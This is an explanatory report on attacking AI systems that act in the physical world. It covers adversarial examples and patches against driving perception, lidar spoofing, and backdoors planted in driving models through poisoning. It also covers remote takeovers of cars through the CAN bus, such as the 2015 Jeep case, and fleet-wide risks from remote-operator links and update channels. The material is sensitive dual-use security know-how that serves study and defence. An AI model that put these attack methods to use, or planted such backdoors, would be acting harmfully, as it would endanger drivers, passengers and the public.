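# Hacking AI systems in the physical world: self-driving vehicles, security gates and weapons

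## What does it mean to hack a machine that senses and acts?

Some artificial-intelligence systems act directly on the physical world. A driverless car steers and brakes, a face-recognition gate lets people through or holds them back, and an armed drone can follow a target its software picked out of a video image. In broadly the same way, each system's sensors take measurements, a trained model (a program whose behaviour comes more from examples than from hand-written rules) uses them to identify what is there, and other software turns the result into movement. An attacker who corrupts any of these steps may be able to make the machine do something its owner never wanted.

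Hacking ordinarily means breaking into a computer, and the law developed around that meaning. But somebody can now make a driverless car misread a stop sign without touching its computers. In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) asked whether this counts as hacking under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main US anti-hacking statute. They applied the statute to a series of hypothetical cases and found the answer unclear. One difficulty is that makeup that defeats facial recognition relies on much the same technical principle as a doctored road sign, and few people would want to prosecute someone for wearing it.

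How an attack works matters more for understanding these machines than its legal label. A *software compromise* gives the attacker unauthorised access to a system's computers, networks or accounts, so that it carries out the attacker's commands. A *deception attack* leaves the software intact but manipulates what the system senses so that it makes a wrong decision. Passwords and encryption help protect against software compromise, but they can't stop someone from deceiving a vehicle by putting a sticker on a road sign.

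### From sensor to action

As a driverless car approaches a stop sign, its cameras record images, its lidar measures distance by timing the return of its own laser pulses, and radar, a satellite receiver and motion sensors provide more data. *Perception* software searches this data for road objects. A detector draws a box round the sign in each camera frame and labels it, and a tracker links the boxes across frames so that the car keeps a single record of the sign. *Localisation* works out where the car is, often by matching sensor data against a detailed map. *Prediction* estimates where cyclists and other cars will be in a few seconds. *Planning* uses all of this to choose a path and speed, in this case stopping at the line, and *control* converts the plan into braking and steering.

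Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey in computer security), found that this modular design was predominant in industry-grade systems. The alternative is a single network that turns camera images into steering commands. They regarded such networks as demonstrations, and Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a later survey of 121 papers, still left them out. Findings about where along the chain an error disappears may therefore not apply to cars that use a single network.

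The chain is also a loop, because each movement of the car changes what its sensors measure next. *SoK* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how an error can travel round this loop. False readings from a motion sensor trigger image stabilisation for a movement that never happened, which blurs the picture and causes the detector to mislabel an object in it.

A wrong output matters more when no one is watching the road. The Society of Automotive Engineers grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. Levels 1 and 2 are *driver assistance*. The system handles either steering or speed at level 1 and both at level 2, but the driver must watch throughout and be ready to take over. Shen and colleagues place Tesla's Autopilot in this category. Levels 4 and 5 are *driverless operation*, in which no human in the vehicle is expected to intervene. Level 4 cars, such as robotaxis, work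 only in set places and conditions, while level 5 cars would have no such limits. Level 3 falls between the two categories because the driver may look away but must take over on request.

A supervising driver can notice that something is wrong and brake, if there is time. A driverless car has no driver in the cabin to do this, but it usually combines several kinds of sensor with a detailed map, which prevents some simple attacks. Zhang and colleagues, for example, treat making a camera misread a traffic sign as workable only where the car has no map data to contradict the camera. A result from a camera-guided car with driver assistance is therefore weak evidence about a robotaxi, and vice versa.

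A security gate has a much shorter chain, because it doesn't have to plan a route or predict traffic. At a face-recognition gate, a camera photographs a face, software reduces the picture to a list of numbers and compares it with the numbers stored for an enrolled person, and the gate opens if the two lists are close enough. A weapons detector sorts what its sensors register into harmless and suspicious. If something looks suspicious, it raises an alert and a guard normally steps in. The shorter chain gives an attacker fewer places to interfere, but it also leaves fewer later stages that could compensate for a mistake. At an unattended gate, a single wrong comparison may be enough to open the door.

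### Three points of attack

The software is the traditional target. An intruder can plant malware, alter the messages that pass between modules, or take over an outside connection the machine depends on. Shen and colleagues single out two such connections in driverless cars, the channel that delivers map updates and the one remote operators use to move a car that has stopped in a safe state. An intruder inside the system can send false data straight to the planning module without staging a convincing scene on the road. The well-known remote takeover of a Jeep was a software compromise. At a gate, the equivalent targets are the list of enrolled people and the controller that releases the lock.

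People with no access to the machine can still tamper with what it senses. Xu and colleagues define the attacker as someone who cannot change the vehicle's settings or install anything on it, and can only alter the surroundings or interfere with the sensor data. Altering the surroundings includes placing stickers, posters or oddly shaped objects, or holding a photograph up to a face scanner. Interfering with the sensor means *spoofing* it, or sending it a false signal that it accepts as real, such as a laser pulse timed to look like an echo of the lidar's own pulse.

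An attacker can also compromise the model before anyone installs it. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), uses the term *poisoning* for tampering with the training data, the model's parameters or the training code, and includes suppliers who slip malicious code into a model they pass on. The result may be a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears. In one case in the survey by Shen and colleagues, the trigger for a driving model was an image on a roadside billboard. To use such a backdoor, the attacker must plant the behaviour during training and later put the trigger in front of the sensor. NIST expects exposure to grow as organisations build on ready-made models made by others.

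Researchers have studied some of these points of attack more than others. Of the attacks on cars' AI components that Shen and colleagues counted, 63.0% used altered objects or surroundings, 27.8% used signals aimed at sensors, and only 11.1% used a software compromise or a backdoor. In drone research, software and network attacks made up more than half. The small number of software attacks recorded for cars may reflect what researchers chose to try as much as how well the software resists attack.

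### Adversarial examples

Many deception attacks rest on the *adversarial example*, an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a trained model gives a wrong answer. Let *x* be the original input, for instance a camera image written as a list of pixel values, let *f* be the model and *y* the correct answer. The attacker looks for a change *δ* such that

*f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *y*, with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*.

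Here ‖*δ*‖ is the size of the change and *ε* is the limit on it. If size means the largest change to any single pixel, a person cannot tell the changed picture from the original when *ε* is small. A targeted attack also requires *f*(*x* + *δ*) to equal a particular wrong answer the attacker has picked.

According to NIST, two groups independently discovered an effective way of finding *δ* in 2013. Training adjusts a model's parameters step by step to reduce its errors. The attacker instead holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the input to increase the error. One calculation gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel would push the model further from the right answer. The attacker changes the pixels accordingly, trims the change back to within *ε*, and repeats. Researchers still debate why this works so widely. One suggested explanation is that models rely on patterns in images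 that predict the label but that people do not use or notice.

An attacker working on a computer can set each pixel exactly, but a physical attacker prints an object once, and a moving camera then photographs it many times a second. An object's apparent size is inversely proportional to its distance, so a sign becomes nine times as wide in the picture as a car drives from 45 metres away to 5. The viewing angle also shifts, because the sign stands beside the road, and sunlight, rain and the camera itself alter the colours and sharpness. A *δ* that works for one frame may well fail in the next. Designers of physical attacks therefore optimise for the average over many random views, a technique called *expectation over transformation*. They choose the *δ* that maximises E[error of *f*(*T*(*x* + *δ*))], where *T* is a randomly drawn combination of size, angle, lighting and so on. They also usually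 limit the area of the change instead of its strength, so the altered patch may look garish but covers only part of the object.

A patch designed to work across a wide range of distances tends to work less well at the distances that matter most. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) optimised one type of stop-sign attack for a narrow range of apparent sizes and then for a broad one, and tested both versions in simulation. The narrow version succeeded in 70.5% of cases on average, and the broad version in 51.9%.

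### What the attacker knows

The calculation described above requires access to the model's internals. An attack that uses this access is a *white-box attack*, one made without it is a *black-box attack*, and researchers call the cases in between *gray-box*. Two thirds of the attacks in the survey by Shen and colleagues were white-box and 9.3% were black-box. This seriously limits what we can infer from them about crime, because a carmaker does not normally publish its detector. Still, NIST describes white-box tests as a way to measure a system against the worst-case adversary.

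One of the two main methods open to black-box attackers is to send the model many inputs and infer from its answers which changes help the attack. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries, according to NIST. That many are easy to send to an online service but hard to make against a passing car, so an attacker would probably need to get the same product and practise on it.

The other way is the *transfer attack*, in which the attacker builds an adversarial example on their own model and then uses it on the target. This can work because models trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between categories, but it can also fail badly. Wang and colleagues printed a stop-sign image supplied by the designers of an earlier attack and tested it on the type of detector it was meant for, using a version from a public software toolbox. The attack worked 5.2% of the time.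 They suspect that the earlier attack had succeeded on a differently trained copy of the detector.

### A fooled component and a fooled machine

*Component-level success* means one part, such as the sign detector, gives a wrong output. *System-level success* means the whole machine behaves wrongly, by braking, steering, opening or firing when it should not, or by failing to when it should.

An attack can fool a car's detector without changing how the car drives. Wang and colleagues tested five combinations of published stop-sign attack and detector in simulated drives at 25 to 35 miles per hour, and none made the car cross the stop line. In the strongest combination, the detector missed the sign 71.2% of the time, averaged over distances up to 45 metres. That figure overstates the attack's effect, because the detector could not detect even an unaltered sign from beyond 20 metres and, by the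 study's own detection rates, would have missed one about 66% of the time over the same range. The attacks also failed because of the tracker, which typically opens a record once an object has appeared in a few consecutive frames and deletes it only after a run of frames without it. Before the car reached its braking distance, the detector still caught the altered signs often enough to keep the record from being deleted. The original attacks had not been optimised for the distances at which braking is decided. When the researchers redesigned them for those distances, violations rose from zero to about 70% on average.

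Later stages can enlarge an error as well as absorb it. Zhang and colleagues consider a false lidar signal that imitates another vehicle. Placing this phantom directly in front of the car is technically hard, but creating a moving one at medium range is easier. From the phantom's path, the prediction module may predict an imminent collision, causing the car to brake hard.

Most of the literature tests individual components rather than whole systems. Only 25.4% of the work that Shen and colleagues reviewed included any system-level test, whereas practically all of the attack research on drones did.

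### Four levels of evidence

How close a test came to reality is a separate matter from what the attack achieved. Four levels are enough to sort the published results:

- *Simulation.* Software stands in for the road, the vehicle or both. It is cheap, safe and repeatable, and as good as its resemblance to the world. Shen and colleagues compared detections of an attacked stop sign in a simulator with detections over 20 real drives and found an average correlation of 0.75, which is encouraging for that one attack.
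- *Bench or model vehicle.* Real sensors or components receive real signals, but in a laboratory or on a small vehicle, without the speed and clutter of traffic.
- *Commercial product under test.* Researchers attack a car, gate or detector that the public can buy, running its maker's own software.
- *Use by a real attacker*, in a crime or a war.

A study that combines tests of differing realism belongs at the level of its least realistic essential part. For example, Wang and colleagues filmed printed signs on a real road, then fed the detection rates into a simulator to see how the car would behave, so their finding about its behaviour is a simulation result.

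Summaries often omit whether an attack was carried out by researchers or by real attackers. The introduction to the NIST taxonomy mentions autonomous vehicles swerving into oncoming lanes, misread stop signs and people misidentified in high-security settings, all in one sentence that identifies neither the attackers nor the targets. It explains only later that many of the attacks it covers have succeeded only in research settings. Its examples of real attackers look rather different. ID.me, a US identity-verification company, found more than 80,000 attempts to deceive its face check in the second half of 2020, some with masks, others with deepfakes or pictures of other people. In a study of a commercial detector for fraudulent web pages, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 images that the detector had marked as uncertain. The fraudsters had cropped, masked or blurred the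 pictures, without computing any perturbation *δ*.

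## Can an attacker take over a car's steering and brakes through its computers?

Researchers have remotely taken over the brakes, and less often the steering, of cars, most of them conventional ones with a person at the wheel. They did it by compromising software, without having to fool a trained model. How much they could control depended on how the computers inside the car exchange messages and, in the best-documented case, on the car's speed.

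### The CAN bus and the way in

A modern car contains dozens of small computers that control parts such as the brakes, power steering, engine, locks and airbags. They exchange short messages over a shared pair of wires called the *CAN bus* (short for controller area network). Any computer can send a message, and all the others receive it and act on the kinds they need. A message in the classic CAN format contains an identifier for its content, such as engine speed, and at most eight bytes of data, but nothing that proves which computer sent it. The brake computer therefore can't reliably distinguish a genuine request to brake from a well-formed one sent by an intruder on the same wires.

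This was a reasonable design when the German supplier Bosch developed the CAN bus in the 1980s. The carmaker fitted every device on the wires, and nothing connected them to the outside world. Engineers worried about electrical noise and broken parts, so many messages include a checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the message that exposes accidental corruption. The checksum doesn't prevent forgery, because anyone who knows the formula can calculate a correct one. Valasek and Miller (2015), in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, recovered the formula for a Jeep from one of the maker's software updates.

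Carmakers then connected their cars to the outside world. The infotainment unit (the radio and touchscreen) gained Bluetooth and Wi-Fi, and the *telematics unit* linked the car to the mobile network and the maker's servers. Carmakers also added self-parking and lane-keeping, which work only if the steering computer accepts commands over the CAN bus. Valasek and Miller attributed their earlier success in steering cars with injected messages to these features.

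A remote attacker usually starts at one of the car's outside connections, takes control of the infotainment or telematics unit, and uses it to send messages on the CAN bus. The control computers then act on those messages. In many cars, a separate chip or gateway between the connected unit and the bus passes on only some messages, so the attacker has to get past that too. Many published attacks get no further than the infotainment unit.

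### The first demonstrations

In 2010 researchers from the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego injected messages into the CAN bus of a car believed to be a 2009 Chevrolet Malibu. They could falsify the speedometer, kill the engine and affect the brakes. Critics replied that anyone with that much physical access could simply cut a cable.

The same groups answered a year later with *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*, by Checkoway and colleagues (2011). According to Valasek and Miller's summary, they could run their own code in the car without plugging into it, through a music file played on the radio, the Bluetooth connection or the telematics unit. They could then repeat the 2010 attacks, and the telematics route worked from across the country. But neither paper named the car or gave enough detail for others to repeat the work.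 When Valasek and Miller later published attacks on a Ford Escape and a Toyota Prius, the industry again pointed out that they had needed physical access. Toyota said it focused on preventing remote, wireless hacking and believed its systems were robust.

### The 2015 Jeep Cherokee

Chris Valasek, of the security company IOActive, and Charlie Miller, then at Twitter, set out to remove that objection. They compared the internal networks of many vehicles on paper and chose the 2014 Jeep Cherokee because it had many outside connections, a simple network and many computer-controlled features, and because they could afford it. The Jeep was therefore close to a best case for the attacker, although they noted that this did not make other makers' cars secure.

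The weakness was in the radio's software, which included a service that passed commands between the radio's own programs. That service also accepted commands from outside, with no password. The researchers first reached it over the car's Wi-Fi, which has a range of about 32 metres and which most owners probably did not pay for. They then found it was also open on the mobile network of Sprint, the carrier that connected the cars. Sprint didn't block traffic between its customers' devices, although the researchers had expected it to, so Valasek in Pittsburgh could contact the Jeep in St. Louis. The attacker did need a Sprint connection, as CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, also recorded.

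Control of the radio let the researchers track the car's location and control the air conditioning, volume and screen, but not the car's movement. The radio's main processor could not send CAN messages, but it could replace the software on a second chip that did. That chip did not require a digital signature (cryptographic proof that software comes from the maker), so the researchers could install a modified version that passed on messages they chose. Working out how to write it took several weeks. Their messages could then reach the engine, brakes and steering, because the radio was connected to both of the Jeep's CAN buses, including the one those systems used.

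They could then operate the turn signals and door locks and falsify the rev counter by sending the kinds of messages that circulate in normal driving. Interfering with the engine or disabling the brakes required diagnostic messages, the kind a mechanic's equipment sends, and most control computers ignore those when the car is going faster than about 5 to 10 miles per hour.

Steering the Jeep was difficult for a different reason. The Prius's brake computer had acted on whichever of two conflicting commands arrived more often, so the researchers only had to send theirs more frequently. The Jeep's parking-assist system shut itself off when commands conflicted. To steer, the researchers first had to disable the real parking-assist unit, which again required diagnostic messages that worked only when the car was moving slowly.

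In the famous highway demonstration, Wired reporter Andy Greenberg drove the Jeep while the two researchers attacked it from miles away (Fortune, 2015). They cut the transmission and later disabled the brakes, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch, according to Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*. The researchers report in their own paper that the brake attack worked only at low speed, but losing power in fast traffic is also dangerous. The attack succeeded against a complete, unmodified commercial vehicle.

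A year later the pair bypassed the speed restriction. Engadget's *Jeep hackers return to take over your steering wheel* (2016) described how they jerked the wheel 180 degrees while the car was moving, applied the parking brake and interfered with the cruise control. They used the same model of Jeep, without the security update. Fiat Chrysler objected that they had not shown a new way to gain remote access and that its earlier fixes ruled out a remote version of the attack. The researchers disputed the second point.

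### How Fiat Chrysler repaired 1.4 million vehicles

Valasek and Miller also tried to estimate how many vehicles had the same weakness. One scan of the Sprint network found 2,695 vehicles, with 21 duplicates. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population from how often they catch the same animal twice, and a low rate of repeats implies a large population. The same reasoning gave

(2,694 × 2,694) / 19 ≈ 382,000,

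where 19 is the number of duplicates less two, a correction for small samples. Allowing for error, they put the total between 292,000 and 471,000. They admitted that a single scan did not quite fit the method's assumptions, and the estimate turned out to be far too low. The recall covered 1,416,903 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017), a form that the carmaker fills in for the US road-safety regulator.

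The company already knew about the weakness. FCA US (2015), Fiat Chrysler's American arm, wrote in a chronology for the regulator that an outside security test had found the open connection in January 2014. The company put improvements into new cars from July 2014, but owners of cars already on the road got none until 16 July 2015, eighteen months after the test and nine months after Valasek and Miller first reported the exposed service. Wired published its story on 21 July, and the regulator asked for a safety recall the same day. Sprint closed the connection across its network by 23 July.

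FCA US agreed to the recall but maintained that the weakness was not legally a defect. Its recall report stated that exploiting the weakness had required "physical access to a subject vehicle", whereas Valasek and Miller wrote that the attack needed no physical contact. The company may have meant the car that the two men bought and studied to prepare the attack. FCA US knew of no unauthorised remote access outside research, and NHTSA (2015) listed no crashes or injuries when it opened its own inquiry into the recall.

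Installing the repair took much longer than writing it, because owners had to plug in a USB stick or visit a dealer. Based on the figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017), 38% of vehicles had been repaired by October 2015, 68% by the following January and just under 99% by July 2017. In the meantime, Sprint's change protected the unrepaired cars from long-distance attack. Someone within Wi-Fi range could still attack them, although by the company's count only about 3% of owners subscribed to the hotspot.

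In September 2016 Keen Lab, a research group at the Chinese technology company Tencent, took over an unmodified Tesla Model S through its web browser and applied the brakes from 12 miles away while the car was moving. Tesla said the attack required the car to join a malicious Wi-Fi hotspot first. It sent its cars a fix over the air within ten days and began to require digital signatures on software for their control computers. In 2017 Keen Lab bypassed that check on a Model X and gained access to the brakes again, and Tesla issued another fix. Neither public demonstration included the steering.

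### What recent break-ins have reached

An audit by Kaspersky, a Russian cybersecurity company, is the closest recent parallel to the Jeep. Ten years after the Jeep, the auditors found that an outsider could again replace the software on a unit next to a car's CAN bus. They first found a flaw in a public web application run by a carmaker's contractor. Weak passwords and badly stored credentials then led them to the servers that manage the cars' telematics units. From there they could load modified software onto a telematics unit, which gave them access to the CAN bus and, through it, the engine and transmission.

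Gadget's *Kaspersky exposes car takeover flaw* (2025) reported that attackers could force a gear change or switch off the engine in a moving car. It described no test drive in which the auditors did either, so the claim seems to describe what the access would allow. It did not list brakes or steering among the functions attackers could control. Kaspersky did not name the carmaker, and Gadget gave no date for a fix.

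*Remote Exploitation of Nissan Leaf* (Evdokimov and Motspan, 2025) describes another attack chain, which started from a Bluetooth flaw in a Leaf made in 2020 and went on to the CAN bus, where the researchers had to deal with a gateway that filters messages. SecurityWeek's *Nissan Leaf Hacked for Remote Spying, Physical Takeover* (2025) described the result as a takeover of various physical functions. The researchers say these included steering, as in the earlier Jeep attack.

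PCA Cyber Security, a testing company, hacked into a Volkswagen ID.4 through Bluetooth, but its demonstration showed more about privacy than driving. At its Budapest laboratory, PCA showed The Times that it could turn up the heating and operate the wipers and sunroof. It also read messages and contacts from a connected phone, recorded a conversation through the emergency-call microphone, and could track the car as it moved. Cybernews' *Experts hacked Volkswagen systems to turn up heat and secretly listen* mentioned no control of the brakes, gears or steering. An attacker would need to be within Bluetooth range, perhaps in a car driving alongside, and trick someone into accepting the pairing.

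Volkswagen replied that there had never been any risk to the safety of its customers or vehicles. PCA's findings don't contradict this if safety means only steering and brakes, but a broader definition might include protection from a stranger recording a driver's conversation. The company's repair is easier to criticize, because it did not begin sending updates to hundreds of thousands of cars until 18 months after it learned of the flaws.

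Bluetooth software often comes from a supplier, which adds to the delay. In 2025 PCA disclosed PerfektBlue, a set of four flaws in a component made by OpenSynergy. CyberScoop reported that Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and Skoda cars used the component. BeyondMachines, a security news site, reported that PCA had told OpenSynergy in May 2024, and listed the infotainment system of Volkswagen's ID line among those affected. After the supplier corrects its component, each carmaker still has to add the correction to its own software, test it and get it into cars.

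Repairs to a maker's servers can be much quicker. In February 2026, security researchers Shubham Shah and Sam Curry got into the login servers of two car brands through an administration page that still accepted its default password. They changed the login details on a test customer's account, signed in through the ordinary app, and unlocked and started the car with its owner present. Infosecurity Magazine's *Default Admin Password Let Researchers Unlock and Start Cars* (2026) reported in November, when the findings came out, that both makers fixed the flaw about two hours after hearing of it. The February date comes from *İki otomobil markasında güvenlik açığı* (2026), by the Turkish broadcaster NTV.

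Shah and Curry could do whatever the owner's app could do, but they did not access the CAN bus. According to Cybernews' *Two carmakers breached with “admin” password*, the app could control the locks, start and stop the engine, sound the horn, flash the hazard lights and locate the car. The accounts describe a test on a parked car, and none describes stopping an engine in traffic. However, the researchers believed they could have opened a session for any customer on the affected servers, and the owner's app would have stayed logged in.

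In July 2026 Shah found another route, through one of the makers' Australian systems, and used it to unlock a test car. The attack could start from a number plate. Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock* (2026) reported that he had an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, search the server for undocumented addresses, and that it found one that let him overwrite any user's password. Shah's post gave no repair date for the Australian flaw.

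The pair had found similar flaws before. Curry's *Hacking Subaru* describes one from November 2024 that let them lock, unlock, start, stop and locate Subaru cars in three countries. Subaru patched it within a day. His earlier *Web Hackers vs. The Auto Industry* lists similar access to cars from Kia, Honda, Nissan and others using only a vehicle's identification number.

Alarms added after a car leaves the factory can also give attackers a way in. Some US dealers fit Bluetooth-controlled alarms and wire them into the locks, immobiliser, ignition or CAN bus, and a later owner may not know the alarm is there. In *Evaluating the Security of BLE-controlled Aftermarket Car Security Systems*, Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimated that more than two million vehicles have a vulnerable unit of this kind, and that tens of thousands have one with remote start.

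### Have the flaws moved out of the car?

These cases fit a broader shift in where car software flaws are found. Srijita Basu and colleagues, at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology, compared 413 vulnerabilities the car industry reported between 2022 and 2024 with data from a decade earlier. The older flaws were concentrated in the vehicles' own control systems. The share in mobile apps, web services and cloud servers has since nearly tripled, according to Chip.pl, a Polish technology site, and more of them now rate as serious or critical.

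Counts like these depend on where people look as well as where the flaws are. Anyone can examine a web server from a desk, but examining a brake computer means buying a car and taking it apart. PCA's own count of new automotive vulnerabilities rose by 30% in one quarter, to 345 in the second quarter of 2026, and it's unlikely that cars became that much less secure in three months.

The shift still seems real, since makers have moved many functions onto servers that did not exist a decade ago. It is only partly reassuring about steering and brakes. Most server flaws give an attacker access to the doors, the ignition and the owner's data, but Kaspersky's auditors also started with a web application and reached the CAN bus, because the servers they got into could change the software inside the car.

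### When software does the driving

Two of the Jeep's protections worked because a person was supposed to be steering. The car didn't need to accept diagnostic commands at speed, and its computers only turned the wheel for parking or for small corrections in the lane. A car that drives itself on a highway has to accept large steering commands from a computer at speed. Its maker can still limit how sharply the wheel may turn at a given speed, but can't block such commands altogether.

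An intruder who controls the driving computer could send false steering commands from the same computer that normally issues the genuine ones. This would avoid the conflict that occurred in the Jeep, where the system shut down when it detected false commands competing with genuine ones. In *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Keen Lab showed something close to this by taking control of a Model S's Autopilot computer and steering the car with a game controller. Tesla said it had already fixed the flaw.

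The intruder could also falsify the data sent to the planning software, for instance by deleting a parked lorry from the list of detected objects. The resulting steering commands would be valid, so checks on the CAN bus would not detect the attack.

A driverless car also has no driver who might notice the attack and brake. It could partly compensate by comparing its actual movement with its planned path and stopping if they diverge. This works only if the intruder has not reached the computer making the comparison, which depends largely on how well the maker has separated the car's networks.

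None of the recent break-ins described here involved a driverless car, so this reasoning is based on how the machines work, not on a test. In PortSwigger's *Grand hack auto*, Curry raised the same concern about carmakers' servers. He said that most makers' remote systems could so far only track, unlock and start a car, and that he feared commercial pressure would lead companies to rush out half-finished systems for vehicles that really can be controlled remotely. Operators of driverless taxis already keep remote links to their cars. If a maker's servers can send driving commands, a forgotten factory password on one of them could let an attacker send those commands too.

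## Could one break-in affect a whole fleet?

Someone who hacks a car over Bluetooth can reach only that car. The cars in a robotaxi fleet run the same software, use the same trained models and stay in contact with the same company, so an attacker who compromised something they share might reach all of them. The main shared points of attack are the link to the company's remote staff, the channel for software updates, the access that suppliers keep after a sale, and the trained model.

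### What remote staff can tell a car to do

Driverless-car companies employ people to help when the driving software can't resolve a situation, such as an unusual road closure. In *remote assistance*, the car sends a request, and an employee answers a question or suggests a path. The driving software checks the suggestion against its sensor data before following or rejecting it. In *remote driving*, the employee steers and brakes from a distance. The difference matters for security because someone who stole an employee's login could do whatever that employee can do, but no more than that if the system works as described.

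On 4 February 2026 the US Senate's commerce committee held a hearing on self-driving cars. The committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces February 4th Hearing on Autonomous Vehicles* lists witnesses including Lars Moravy, a Tesla vice president, and Mauricio Peña, chief safety officer of Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns* (2026) says Peña confirmed that some of the people assisting Waymo's cars work in the Philippines, which alarmed members of both parties. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Senator Edward Markey called the overseas operators unacceptable and a safety issue. He objected that nobody knew whether they held US driving licences, and that Waymo was sending abroad the few human jobs its cars still needed.

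The day before, Senator Markey had written to seven companies to ask how their remote staff work, according to his office's announcement, *Senator Markey Opens Investigation into Autonomous Vehicle Companies* (2026).

Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that remote staff at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, can only offer information or advice. Waymo described much the same arrangement in its reply, with about 70 agents on duty at any time for more than 3,000 vehicles. About half of its agents are in the Philippines. Most exchanges last seconds, and the car usually resolves the issue itself before an agent answers.

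Waymo has one tool that goes beyond advice. A specially trained US team can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 miles per hour, with its wheels at a fixed angle, to get it off a fast road. Waymo said it had never used the tool outside training.

Tesla gives its staff more power than Waymo does. According to Tesla's reply, they can lock or unlock the doors, reboot systems, change the destination and, as a last resort, drive the car. They can take over only at 2 miles per hour or less and can then drive at up to 10. A stolen Tesla login might let an attacker move a car slowly, while most Waymo logins would only let the attacker give the car bad advice.

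All these limits come from the companies' own accounts of their security and should count as untested claims. Waymo and Tesla both described encrypted connections and logins that require a physical security device. Waymo also said that TÜV SÜD, a certification company, had audited its cybersecurity, but the checks Waymo described were on training and working practices, and it mentioned no attempt to break in. Aurora claimed that outsiders cannot drive its trucks remotely because the trucks are not designed to accept remote steering or braking. That holds only while the truck's software is intact. Hackers sent the Jeep steering commands through its radio, even though Chrysler hadn't designed it to accept them.

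Markey's objection is mostly about who holds the logins. More offices and contractors give an attacker more people to bribe or trick, but what those people can do matters at least as much. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reported that only Waymo's US team could move a stopped vehicle.

### Stopping cars without steering them

A company can stop a car without steering it. On 6 July 2026 a Waymo representative called the police in San Mateo, California, about two passengers who looked drunk on the car's internal camera and seemed to be firing a gun out of the window. They were 15-year-olds with toy guns. Police said the operator told them the car was having issues and was disabled, according to KTVU's *Teens detained in San Mateo after drinking alcohol, shooting toy guns* (2026). Michigan Public (2026) also reported that police said Waymo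 had disabled the vehicle. According to officials cited in Ding's *Police detain 2 teens after a joy ride in a Waymo* (2026), the company "remotely forced the vehicle into a parking lot".

The police were not giving a technical description. Most likely, Waymo ordered the car to end the trip and the car's own software did the driving, which would fit what the company told Markey. Even so, the company apparently ended a ride against its passengers' wishes, without waiting for the car to request help.

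Waymo had already given a similar order to many cars at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco that affected 130,000 customers at one point left Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing, Fortune (2025) reported. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but occasionally asks a remote employee to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day and sent so many requests together that a backlog formed, leaving some cars waiting in traffic for an answer. Some stalled robotaxis also blocked others, according to a Stanford CIS commentary. Waymo then suspended the service, told the fleet to pull over and park, and brought the cars back to their depots in waves.

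The December incident was an accident, but it suggests two things an attacker might try. One is to flood or slow the link so that cars wait for answers. Waymo says a car that loses contact can find a place to pull over, but the problem in December was late answers, not lost contact. The other is to take control of the command that tells cars to pull over. If the cars pulled over safely, this would cause a traffic jam rather than a series of crashes, although a jam can also delay ambulances.

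Waymo's cars caused another jam on 4 July 2026, when more than 30 got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks, according to KQED. Several ran out of battery, according to The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). No investigator appears to have traced a fleet-wide stoppage to an attack, although a company might not notice an attack or might choose not to disclose it. People have obstructed robotaxis without hacking them, by placing false orders and by standing in their way.

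### Software updates and suppliers

An attacker who controlled the update channel could change how cars drive, as well as stop them. A malicious update could spread as fast as a legitimate one. Fiat Chrysler needed two years to get its repair into nearly all the recalled Jeeps, but within days of the December jam, Waymo was sending its whole fleet a change to how cars handle power cuts.

Digital signatures are the usual protection. If the car checks them properly, an attacker has to steal the maker's signing key or slip code into the software before the maker signs it. Peña (2026) told the Senate in *Written Testimony* that Waymo issues no update until three layers of internal review have approved it. The reviews he described assess whether the software drives safely. They might catch a malicious change made during development, but they wouldn't stop an intruder who could send updates without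 review.

Sometimes the owner of a fleet doesn't control the channel for remote updates. In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested what its suppliers could reach in two electric buses, a new one from the Chinese maker Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch maker VDL. Fortune (2025) reported that Ruter took the buses into an underground mine to shut out external signals. Only the Yutong bus could receive updates over the air. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* states that Yutong could reach the controls for the bus's battery and power supply through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that Yutong could, in theory, stop the bus or make it unusable.

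Yutong replied that remote control was "technically impossible". According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said that the telematics unit has no physical connection to the steering, propulsion or brakes, and that updates need the operator's approval and affect only comfort, display and diagnostic functions. Electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway* (2025) reported a similar denial.

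Ruter and Yutong were partly answering different questions. Ruter did not claim that Yutong could steer a bus, and cutting the power would stop a bus without any control of the steering. But they seem to disagree about whether the remote connection can affect the power supply, and Ruter's public account has too little technical detail to settle this. Ruter tested a commercial product and reported finding access, but did not report using that access to stop the bus.

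An outside attacker might also exploit a supplier's access. Ruter reported that experts had found flaws, since fixed by the provider, in a separate Chinese update platform whose customers included Yutong. Restrictions on foreign vehicle software address distrust of the supplier, but attackers can hack a trusted supplier too. Sustainable Bus noted that other new buses, including a Mercedes model, also take updates over the air.

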